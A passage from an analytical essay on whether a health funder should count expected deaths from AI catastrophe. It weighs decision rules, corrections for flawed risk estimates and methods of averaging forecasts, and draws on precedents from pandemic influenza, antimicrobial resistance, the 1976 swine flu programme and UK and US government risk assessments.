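With maxmin, that decision can settle the outcome. If the committee judges by total deaths and knows that the research works, the research wins whenever the top of the range is above 1.2%. With the top at 1% instead of 10%, the research averts at most 820 expected deaths, so the health programme wins. If the committee judges by the guaranteed difference, the research wins only if the bottom of the range is above 1.2%, so a single respected sceptic can block it. In either case, one extreme forecaster could decide the grant, however many others disagreed.

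The range would also be hard for an outsider to interpret. Klibanoff and colleagues point out that in the maxmin model a wider set of probabilities may reflect poorer information, greater caution, or both. If a committee says it considers any probability from 0.01% to 10% reasonable, a critic can't tell how much of that width comes from poor evidence and how much from the committee's caution.

Extreme forecasts have less influence in the smooth model because the committee can give them little weight. But somebody has to choose the weights, and those are subjective probabilities too. A Bayesian will ask why the committee does not just average the forecasts using those weights.

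Gilboa and Marinacci answer that admitting ignorance can be more rational than basing a weighty decision on an arbitrary number. That is fair, but the ends of a range can be just as arbitrary. The committee could at least limit manipulation by choosing how to set the range before it sees the forecasts. For example, it could decide to discard the highest and lowest tenth of a panel's answers. It should also publish the probability at which its decision would change, which in this example is 1.2%. Critics could then argue about whether the risk is above or below that figure, which is easier than agreeing on the whole range.

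## Model uncertainty: allowing for the estimate itself being wrong

Even a sensible range of forecasts can mislead a committee if the reasoning behind all of them contains the same mistake. The GBD's uncertainty intervals have this weakness, and so does any range of probabilities for AI catastrophe. There are two well-known ways to allow for such mistakes. One tends to raise very small estimates of risk, and the other tends to lower large estimates of the good a grant would do.

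### When a safety argument may be flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly speaking, that is the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

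where the bar means "given". Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk in that case is also 1 in 1,000. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much likelier explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

The correction raises very small estimates because the risk can't be much lower. If the argument behind an estimate of one in a billion fails, the risk is probably higher than that. The same chance of a flaw makes little difference to an estimate of 10%. The total would be 9.99% if the risk when the argument fails were 1 in 1,000, and 10.04% if it were 50%. Estimates very close to 100% fall because the risk can't be much higher.

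A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Mistakes can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin greatly underestimated the Earth's age because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 knew the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

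Physicists faced this problem when critics feared that particle accelerators could destroy the Earth. Some worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. A safety analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

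The safety case did turn out to have a flaw. It relied on the fact that planets and stars had survived similar natural collisions, but nobody would be alive to observe a world that had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected the mistake after the collider had been running for five years. Their new estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument does not always mean that the risk is large. Some physicists have still given probabilities too small for any argument to support. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, co-author of a later safety analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

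Allowing for error in the estimate doesn't change most published AI forecasts much, because they are already high. It matters more for a committee member who considers the risk practically zero. Suppose she estimates it at one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that her argument is wrong and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then about 0.05%, or 410,000 expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill 820 million people.

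She could reply that the 1% has no basis. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal describes a man who knows nothing about volcanoes. He gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a huge eruption within 50 years because a lower figure would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%. Anyone who fills a gap in an argument with a number that merely sounds modest can make the same mistake.

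### When a grant looks too good

GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) makes the opposite correction. In it, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator, objects to donors who multiply several guesses together and give to whichever cause has the highest result.

His argument starts with online reviews. The website BeerAdvocate treats every beer as if it already had ten average reviews with a score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore gets

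(3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 = 3.97,

while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets 4.70. The ten imaginary reviews act as a prior, meaning what someone believes before seeing the evidence. The less evidence a beer has, the closer its score stays to the prior.

For grants, Karnofsky assumes that both the true values and the errors in the estimates follow normal distributions, or bell curves. Let the prior have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and let the estimate be *x* with an error whose standard deviation is *e*. The adjusted value is

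(*m*/*s*² + *x*/*e*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²).

This is an average of the prior and the estimate in which the more precise one gets more weight. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, worked out the implications at GiveWell's request. With a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 100 with an error of 100 becomes

(100/10,000) / (1 + 1/10,000) ≈ 0.01.

With an error of 10 the same estimate would become 0.99, and with an error of 1 it would become 50.

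Karnofsky uses the formula to answer "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get them. A simple expected-value calculation favours paying, since the stranger can always name a number large enough to outweigh the low probability. But if the error grows with the claim, a claim of size *X* has an adjusted value of *X*/(*X*² + 1), so above 1, larger claims have lower adjusted values than smaller ones.

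That result depends on using a normal distribution, which treats a value of 100, a hundred standard deviations above the prior mean, as practically impossible. The analysis also works on logarithms, as Karnofsky mentions, but the answer is then very different. Suppose a typical grant is worth 1, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and the estimate of 100 is uncertain by the same factor. The adjusted median is then 10 and the mean is about 38. Larger claims are discounted more, but they never become worth less than smaller ones. The logarithmic version probably fits research better, because a few projects, such as those behind the AIDS drugs, save far more lives than the typical one.

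### The optimizer's curse

A committee that compares many grants has another reason to distrust the highest estimate. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimate will on average be worth less than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. A forum entry, *Optimizer's curse*, quotes the paper's example of three options that are all worth zero, with estimation errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so it is too high by 0.85 on average. With 100 such options, the average overestimate would be about 2.5.

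The curse favours the options with the most uncertain estimates. Suppose ten grants have the same true value, nine of the estimates have a standard error of 1, and the tenth has a standard error of 10. The tenth will rank first about 44% of the time, compared with 10% if all the standard errors were equal. It will also rank last about 44% of the time, but this doesn't offset the bias because funders choose from the top of the list. An AI grant ranked among disease grants would be in much the same position as the tenth.

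In a 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler explain that a faulty simulation produced the wrong figures for expected disappointment in one of their charts, though the general pattern still held.

### Where the prior comes from

Ord and colleagues adjust the probability of a catastrophe, while Karnofsky adjusts the value of an action, so a committee could consistently raise a tiny estimate of AI risk and still discount a researcher's claim about how much a grant would reduce it. But both corrections need a number that the original argument does not supply. Ord and colleagues need the risk if the argument fails, and Karnofsky needs the prior.

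Data can sometimes provide a prior. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a similar paper published a year later. This method estimates the typical value and spread from the whole group of options, then moves each estimate toward that typical value. A funder with records of several hundred completed stroke grants could do the same.

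Karnofsky admits that choosing a prior is much harder without such records. He asks whether the prior for a deworming charity should be the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and adds that nobody has those figures. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) criticises the idea that a Bayesian prior corrects the optimizer's curse. A committee that cannot estimate the value of one AI grant will usually find it just as hard to estimate the value of such grants in general.

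The choice of a fallback probability can determine the result, and that choice depends on the disputed question of which reference class to use. LEAP's median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is rapid. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 50% chance that the reasoning behind this forecast is worthless. The combined probability is about 0.5% if the committee compares AI with electricity and falls back on 0.001%, but 5.5% if it compares AI with the arrival of humans and falls back on 10%.

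### How to average 0.1% and 25%

The two corrections also average differently. Ord and colleagues' formula is an ordinary weighted average of two probabilities. Karnofsky's formula, applied to logarithms, gives a weighted geometric mean, which for two equally weighted numbers is the square root of their product.

The difference is large when forecasts are far apart. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics started with a median of 0.1% and the concerned participants with 25%. The table combines these medians in different ways, including averaging the odds, which some forecasters do instead of averaging probabilities. For illustration, it applies each result to an event that kills 820 million people.

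| Method | Combined probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.6% | 103 million |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.8% | 15 million |
| Geometric mean of the probabilities | 1.6% | 13 million |

Calculating expected burden requires the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, because expected deaths are proportional to probability. The two groups' forecasts imply 820,000 and 205 million expected deaths. If the committee trusts both groups equally, the expected burden is the average, 103 million. *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends the same method for someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and does not know whom to trust.

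Supporters of the geometric mean of the odds can argue that it gives the same result whether the committee averages the forecasts before or after updating them on new evidence. The arithmetic mean does not. Suppose both groups learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The sceptics should move from 0.1% to 1% and the concerned participants from 25% to 77%, giving an arithmetic mean of 39%. If the committee had averaged first and then applied the evidence to 12.6%, it would have reached 59%.

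The arithmetic mean can also pass this test if the committee updates the weight it gives each group. The new evidence was more likely under the concerned participants' view, so they now get 76% of the weight, and the weighted average is again 59%.

The geometric mean is more reasonable when the forecasts are noisy estimates of the same quantity, because it may then be a good estimate of the median of the remaining uncertainty. But expected burden depends on the mean, which is higher than the median when the distribution has a longer upper tail, as with the grant that had a median value of 10 and a mean of 38.

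An average also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. If there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%, the risk is probably very low, yet its mean is 5.1%. Two people with this same view could therefore report it differently, one as "probably below 1%" and the other as "5% on average". Only the average belongs in the calculation of expected deaths, but the committee can use the other report to judge how valuable it would be to find out which case is true.

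The drawback of the arithmetic mean is that high forecasts dominate it. If the sceptics had said one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the mean would have dropped only from 12.55% to 12.5%. In a panel of 100, a single member who is certain of catastrophe adds a percentage point to the mean. The committee can give less weight to people whose forecasts it has reason to distrust, but it should not switch to the geometric mean just to reduce the influence of high forecasts.

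### Multiplying several uncertain steps

Forecasters often split an AI catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities. Suppose Dana gives each of three steps a 10% chance and Erik gives each 90%. Dana's overall probability is then 0.1%, Erik's is 73%, and the mean of the two is 36.5%.

Some analysts treat the answers to each step as interchangeable, so a simulated forecaster might take Dana's number for one step and Erik's for the others. The eight possible combinations average 12.5%, and their geometric mean is 2.7%. One low answer makes the product low, and high answers elsewhere cannot offset it because no step can exceed 100%. Half of the combinations are below 1%, which supports the claim that the risk is probably low.

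The method's weakness is that it treats a person's answers as unrelated. Somebody who expects AI systems to be hard to control may also expect them to be hard to stop, for the same reasons. Mixing the answers then produces forecasts that nobody holds. A chain of steps also leaves out any route to catastrophe that skips one of them, so the product of the probabilities can be too low even if each probability is right.

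titotal gives an example from politics. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2%, by giving him a 50% chance at each of six stages. Trump won. The likeliest mistake, according to titotal, was to ignore the connection between the stages, since a candidate who survives the early ones has shown strengths that help in the later ones.

### When the tail decides everything

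Averaging works only if the average settles on some value. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that for certain disasters it may not, a result he calls the "dismal theorem".

It rests on two assumptions. The first is that people value an extra unit of consumption more when they have less. In his standard example, a fall to a tenth of current consumption makes that unit worth 100 times as much. The second is that researchers must estimate the spread of future outcomes from limited data. Uncertainty about the spread gives the distribution a fat tail, in which the probability of extreme losses falls only slowly as the losses grow.

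If each step along the tail leads to a disaster that is half as likely but three times as harmful, every step adds 1.5 times as much expected harm as the one before, and the total grows without limit. If each disaster were instead a quarter as likely as the previous one and still three times as harmful, every step would add three-quarters as much, and the total would settle at four times the first amount. Weitzman proved that under his assumptions the total always grows without limit, given any finite amount of data.

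To get a finite answer, Weitzman set a floor under consumption that depends on how highly society values its own survival, and the answer is very sensitive to that value. If society values survival at 1,000 times its consumption, it would give up 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of destruction. At 100 times, it would give up 33%. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among the other disasters that might raise the same problem, although he thought climate change was more worrying than any of them.

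Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that Weitzman's dismal theorem needs very strong assumptions. The tail must be fat relative to how steeply people's losses grow, and a total loss of consumption must be infinitely bad. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 10^−1,000,000. Real societies accept small risks of ruin when avoiding them costs too much.

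Nordhaus distinguishes weak tail dominance, where extreme events matter a great deal but the answer eventually stops changing as rarer events are included, from strong tail dominance, where it keeps changing. He suggests a test based on building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners work out the safe distance for a once-in-a-century earthquake, then repeat the calculation for a once-in-a-thousand-years earthquake and so on. They can choose a rule if the distance stops growing, but no best rule exists if it keeps growing.

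In *Fat-tailed uncertainty in the economics of catastrophic climate change*, Weitzman (2011) answered that different mathematics could have led to similar conclusions. He was more committed to the basic ideas about catastrophic uncertainty than to the details of the theorem.

A burden table passes Nordhaus's test, because a catastrophe cannot kill more people than are alive. The worst outcome still accounts for most of the expected deaths. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. If extinction kills 8.2 billion people and every lesser catastrophe kills 820 million, extinction contributes 246 million of about 320 million expected deaths, or 77%. For the superforecasters, the share is 68%. These shares are approximate, because medians from separate questions do not combine exactly, but both are clearly more than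 half.

Nordhaus also points out that a tail can dominate the expected loss without affecting the choice of policy. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, the losses they would cause shouldn't affect the decision. Similarly, if a grant could prevent AI accidents that kill a tenth of humanity but could do nothing about extinction, the committee should judge it only on the losses from those accidents, which are the smaller part of the AI row.

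### Whether tiny probabilities could swamp the table

Opponents of the AI row fear that once a funder accepts expected deaths, anyone who describes a terrible enough catastrophe can claim most of the budget. This danger is reduced because deaths are capped at the number of people alive. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone adds only about eight expected deaths. To match the 1.52 million annual deaths from foodborne disease, the chance of extinction would have to be about 1 in 5,400 per year. A single row with a tiny probability therefore cannot dominate the table, though many invented threats at 1 in 10,000 each could.

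*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that Pascal's mugging doesn't apply to AI because the probabilities people give are far from tiny. This is a fair answer for the overall risk, but less so for a single grant. If the risk is 0.1% and a project removes one ten-thousandth of it, the project has a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing the catastrophe. That is still 82 expected lives saved, but the project will almost certainly make no difference.

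Such a small effect could also have the wrong sign. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. Funders need a specific reason to think an AI grant is more likely to lower the risk than to raise it.

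A funder could ignore probabilities below a cutoff, such as one in a million. This is easy to administer, but Weitzman objects that such cutoffs are arbitrary. They can also be manipulated, since a risk of five in a million would be ignored if someone split it into ten equal entries. And an estimate may be below the cutoff only because the argument behind it is flawed.

Counting only people now alive limits the number of deaths in any claim, so no cutoff on probability is needed. It also fits a burden table, which measures the health of existing populations. But it leaves out everyone who would have lived later, and Ord and colleagues suggest that losing them may be the greatest loss of all. If the committee included a hundred trillion possible future people, even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction would add 100,000 expected deaths, and the swamping problem would return.

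Pulling extreme estimates toward a prior helps protect a funder's budget from claims of enormous stakes backed by little evidence, but it also makes the funder slow to respond to a true warning about something new. A funder using a strict prior based on past technologies would have discounted warnings about nuclear weapons until somebody built one.

Ord and colleagues prefer to make the estimates more reliable. They recommend that independent teams repeat the calculations, and that a "red team" try to show that a danger is real while a "blue team" tries to assess it objectively. They also recommend supporting a conclusion with several independent arguments. If two such arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used several arguments. Physicists argued that any tiny black holes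 it produced would evaporate, that any that did not evaporate would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, dangerous black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

These checks take time and expert labour. They are harder to arrange for AI because the people best qualified to check a forecast have usually read the papers it was based on.

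## Health threats funded before they had a measured burden

Governments have acted on several threats before anyone could count the victims. These precedents weaken another argument that opponents of the AI row can make, which is that public bodies fund research on harms they can count, so acting on a forecast of something that has never happened would break with practice. The cases differ in how much data lay behind them. Influenza pandemics have a record going back three centuries, while the funders of AI alignment research have offered no estimate of deaths.

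### Expected deaths from influenza pandemics

Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, estimated that influenza pandemics cause an expected 720,000 deaths a year, although in most years they cause none. This expected burden is large enough to rank pandemic influenza among the major infectious diseases. The committee would need the same kind of estimate for AI.

The calculation uses an exceedance probability function, which insurers also use to price flood cover. For each possible death toll, the function gives the chance that a pandemic in the coming year will kill at least that many people. Adding up these chances over all possible tolls gives the average number of deaths per year.

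Fan and colleagues had a historical record for moderate pandemics. Six since the 1700s each killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population, equivalent to between 2 and 6 million people in 2017. For severe pandemics they had only the 1918 outbreak, which killed at least 1.1% of humanity, and the results of insurance models. They put the average yearly toll at 0.05 deaths per 10,000 people from moderate pandemics and 0.93 from severe ones. With a world population of 7.35 billion, that gives

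(0.05 + 0.93) / 10,000 × 7,350,000,000 ≈ 720,000.

Severe pandemics therefore account for 95% of the 720,000 expected deaths a year, and much of that share seems to come from influenza worse than any on record. According to an earlier model that Fan and colleagues cite, a pandemic like that of 1918 would have killed 21 to 33 million people in 2015, and one should occur every 100 to 200 years. That adds 105,000 to 330,000 expected deaths a year, less than half of the total. In the curve Fan and colleagues fitted, a pandemic with ten times the death toll is about 21 times as rare, so each tenfold increase in death toll adds nearly half as many expected deaths as the one before.

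They also valued the losses at about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of global income. Only about $80 billion of this is lost income. The rest is the value they placed on the lives, based on what people will pay or accept for small changes in their risk of dying.

Only 28,000 of the expected pandemic deaths are in high-income countries. A national funder that compares pandemics or AI with its own patients' diseases would need to count only the deaths expected in its own country. The United States has about 4% of the world's people. If an AI catastrophe killed the same share of people in every country, LEAP's forecasts for 2030 would imply about 6,000 expected American deaths a year with slow AI progress and 75,000 with rapid progress.

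Fan and colleagues argued for more spending on preparedness but did not connect their estimate with any particular budget. They cited a report from the US National Academy of Medicine, which argued that policymakers were paying too little attention to risks of this size. COVID-19 appeared about two years after their paper and bore out the general warning, but it is caused by a coronavirus, and they had advised governments to concentrate on influenza.

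Newer estimates use event sets, large collections of simulated disasters. *Global health 2050*, a report on health investment, describes a model by Madhav and colleagues that simulates tens of thousands of respiratory pandemics from historical and biological data. The model estimates how often a virus passes from animals to people and how far it then spreads. To use invented numbers, if 100,000 simulated years contained 700 in which a pandemic killed more than 20 million people, the yearly chance of such a pandemic would be 0.7%. Researchers can check parts of such a model separately, for example by counting how often animal viruses infect people, but the worst pandemics in the set are still extrapolations.

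### Ten million deaths a year from drug resistance

Antimicrobial resistance develops when bacteria and other microbes evolve so that drugs no longer kill them. It was already killing people in 2014, when a review led by the economist Jim O'Neill for the British government estimated that it could cause 10 million deaths a year by 2050. The consultancy KPMG produced the figure. In de Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth (2016), *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance*, three infection specialists reconstructed the calculation:

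1. KPMG took rates of bloodstream infection with three bacteria from a European hospital network in which large specialist hospitals were over-represented. It applied these rates to whole countries, and used the European average for countries outside the network.
2. It multiplied the number of infections by the share of laboratory samples that showed resistance.
3. It added infections of the lungs, urinary tract and surgical wounds, using ratios from two studies that included 12 and four of the relevant bloodstream infections.
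4. It multiplied the result by death rates of between 0.2% and 30%, which came from an earlier European report that did not explain how it had derived them.
5. It assumed that resistance would soon rise by 40 percentage points and then level off, and that the number of infections would double.

The second step can produce large errors where hospitals test few patients. Suppose 1,000 patients have an infection, and it is resistant in 100 of them. Testing everyone would show 10% resistance, but a hospital that tests only the 200 sickest patients might find 80 resistant infections, or 40%. Applying that share to all 1,000 patients gives 400 resistant infections, four times the true number.

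The fifth step has the largest effect where resistance is now rare. If 10% of infections are resistant today, the assumptions raise that share to 50% and double the number of infections, so resistant infections increase tenfold. If 40% are resistant today, the share rises to 80% and resistant infections increase only fourfold. De Kraker and colleagues found no data to support any of the review's future scenarios. The review called its numbers "broad brush estimates" but gave no range around the 10 million.

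These critics agreed that resistance was a serious problem and that governments should act urgently. They objected that an unreliable number could damage the cause, and they wanted governments to pay for better surveillance first.

*Systematic review on genomic insights into antimicrobial resistance in ESKAPE pathogens* cites a later estimate, based on more data, that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, and a forecast of 1.91 million for 2050. These counts cover only deaths that working drugs would have prevented. A broader count includes everyone who died from a resistant infection, whether or not working drugs would have saved them, and rises from 4.71 million in 2021 to a forecast 8.22 million in 2050. The earlier forecast of 10 million is more than five times the newer narrow forecast and about a fifth higher than the broad one.

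O'Neill's review started from 700,000 deaths a year, according to *Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing of Antimicrobial Peptides to Better Predict Efficacy*. Its forecast therefore implied a 14-fold increase, while direct deaths rise by about two-thirds in the newer forecast. The comparison is rough because the review also covered malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. Still, the review seems to have underestimated the current burden and greatly overestimated the growth.

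The data remain patchy. *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025* notes that 48% of countries did not report to WHO's resistance surveillance system in 2023, and that about half of those that did report lacked the means to produce reliable data.

Nobody knows how much funding resulted from the forecast of 10 million deaths a year from antimicrobial resistance. In September 2016 the United Nations General Assembly discussed the problem, and countries reaffirmed that they would write national action plans. De Kraker and colleagues describe commitments to awareness, surveillance and research, but they don't identify any sum that depended on the forecast.

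The old figure is still quoted despite its correction. *Synergistic potential of probiotics and bacteriophages in combating multidrug-resistant microbial infections* quotes the newer estimate for 2021 but, in the next sentence, still projects 10 million deaths a year by 2050. A committee that printed an expected death toll for AI should assume that others will quote it without its label. Researchers could at least replace the figure for resistance, because resistant infections occur every day and hospitals can count them.

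### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976, laboratories found an unfamiliar influenza virus, similar to the virus of 1918, in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Blood tests showed that it had infected more than 200 recruits, but investigators found no cases in the surrounding communities. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) describes the vaccination programme that followed. David Sencer had recommended the programme as director of the Center for Disease Control (CDC), so he was defending his own decision.

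CDC's advisers concluded that a pandemic was possible. Americans under 50 had no antibodies to the virus, and there was enough time to make a vaccine before the next influenza season. Sencer and Millar's account of the decision gives no probability. The memo to the health secretary argued instead that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". This compares the consequences of two mistakes but not their probabilities. The same argument would justify unlimited spending if it were applied to every threat that somebody can describe.

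Past pandemics influenced the decision, but they were a poor guide to when the next one would come. In February 1976 the virologist Edwin Kilbourne wrote that influenza pandemics came every 11 years, and the last had been in 1968. In 2005 *The New York Times* reported that 37 years had passed without one.

Congress approved $137 million for the programme, and health workers vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. The virus never spread. In December officials stopped the vaccinations because Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can cause paralysis, seemed to be more common than expected among recipients. The new health secretary dismissed Sencer the following February.

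*Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* puts the excess in 1976 at about ten cases per million vaccinations, which implies some 450 cases. It also reports that between 3% and 10% of patients with the syndrome die. If the same was true in 1976, the vaccine killed between 14 and 45 people. Suppose vaccination would have saved 10,000 lives in a pandemic, an invented figure. Even with 45 deaths from the vaccine, the programme would have saved lives on average if the chance of a pandemic was above

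45 / 10,000 = 0.45%.

The outcome therefore does not show that the officials misjudged the risk. A more serious criticism is that they combined two decisions. The first, whether to make the vaccine, was urgent because manufacturers grew it in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters. After that, they could not have resumed production for several months. The second was whether to inject people before the virus had spread any further or to stockpile the vaccine, as one CDC adviser wanted.

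The officials feared that the virus would spread faster than any later campaign could vaccinate people, and the programme's pace gives that fear some support. It vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, and at that rate vaccinating all 218 million Americans would have taken about 48 weeks. But stockpiling the vaccine would have spared healthy people its side effects while the officials waited for evidence.

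In the early autumn of 1976, scientists took part in a Delphi exercise, a structured survey of expert judgement, on whether the swine flu vaccination programme should continue. The main finding was that vaccinating only people over 25 would give the best return. President Ford had announced vaccination for everyone months earlier, and Sencer and Millar concede that a presidential initiative is harder to change or stop.

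An AI research grant is more like making the vaccine than injecting people with it. The funder may lose the money, but the grant does not expose millions of people to a side effect, and the funder can decline to renew it if the evidence weakens.

### How the UK's risk register scores likelihood

Some governments now routinely record probabilities based on judgement. The UK's National Risk Register is a public list of emergencies that could harm the country. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, the worst version that is still plausible, and score its impact and likelihood, each from 1 to 5.

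| Likelihood score | Chance of the scenario |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

The UK's National Risk Register estimates the likelihood of malicious acts over two years and of all other risks over five. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the responsible departments set the likelihoods in the 2023 edition using data, modelling and expert analysis, and panels of outside experts challenged the assessments. The 2026 register gives a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen a 5–25% chance and the highest impact score. The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) applies a similar method to health hazards, so British health officials already plan with likelihoods that rest partly on expert judgement.

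The government assesses AI separately as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually erodes security or the economy, and gives it no score of its own. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

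Officials also classify antimicrobial resistance as a chronic risk, so classifying AI this way does not mean they consider it harmless. Departments must show how chronic risks such as AI could worsen the emergencies on the main list, which is close to treating AI as a risk factor instead of a separate cause of death.

If officials did score an AI catastrophe, they could easily place LEAP's forecasts for 2030 on the scale. Raising the weight on rapid progress from 10% to 50% roughly triples the expected deaths, but it would raise the likelihood score by only one point, from 1 to 2. The bands therefore make the dispute over AI look smaller. They also hide large differences in probability, since a chance of 0.19% and a chance of one in a billion both score 1.

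Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that this approach is wrong for AI. They point out that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's register from 2008 to 2020, yet the plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. They also object that the classified assessment behind the register leaves out emerging risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. AI would be above that threshold on LEAP's figures, since even 0.08% over four and a half years is about 1 in 5,600 a year.

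They would instead list many AI crises, ask what a government would need to be able to do in each, and first fund the abilities that would help in most of them. In a small pilot, they rated 13 of 65 abilities. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule they tried.

Scoring abilities against a set of scenarios avoids stating probabilities, but Mengesha and colleagues admit that the choice of scenarios acts as a hidden set of weights. If eight out of ten scenarios involve a loss of control, abilities that help with a loss of control will score well. Supporters of the AI row argue that an empty cell also acts as a hidden weight.

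### RAND's assessment for the US government

A 2022 US law requires a report every ten years on threats that could set back civilisation or end humanity. The report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years and, "where reasonably feasible and credible", estimate the likelihood of each major threat.

The research organisation RAND carried out the first assessment. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, summarise six threats.

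| Threat | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | Once in about 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Rock deposits and ice cores |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Below 1% | Good near-term predictions, weaker for later decades |
| Nuclear war this century | Published estimates from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
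| Severe pandemic | No single figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones |
| AI catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Estimates of how often supereruptions happen have changed a great deal, even though they are based on physical evidence. No supereruption has happened in recorded history, so researchers have estimated the average interval from old rock deposits. Their estimates have ranged from 714,000 years to 17,000, mainly because they made different allowances for deposits that had eroded or had not been found. Ice cores then gave an independent estimate of 14,300 years. Funders have more reason to trust this result than a forecast of AI catastrophe, because the two methods now roughly agree.

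Willis and colleagues examined how each threat might unfold, how good the evidence was and what could be done. They counted damage to ecosystems, social order and people's capabilities as well as deaths. They did not centre the assessment on probabilities because, they say, AI risk is entirely new and there is little evidence for estimating its probability. They expect structured expert elicitation to fall short for threats that are new or poorly understood. They also think that ranking such different threats by probability times harm would hide more than it revealed.

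Their treatment of nuclear war is hard to reconcile with this. They print the range of published estimates even though it runs from almost nothing to over 80%, but their summary gives no range for AI. A range that wide doesn't help rank nuclear war, but readers can see from it how much experts disagree, and the same would be true of a range for AI.

Opponents of the AI row can cite the assessment as their best official precedent. Congress invited a government-funded team, Willis and colleagues, to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and they declined. Yet while they reserved detailed plans for threats with adequate evidence, they also recommended that the federal government fund a larger research programme to reduce the uncertainty about all these threats and improve ways of managing them.

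### Public money for AI alignment research

Governments already fund research on the risk of AI catastrophe. Alignment research studies how to build AI systems that do what people intend and stay under human control. In July 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for this work, with more than £15 million.

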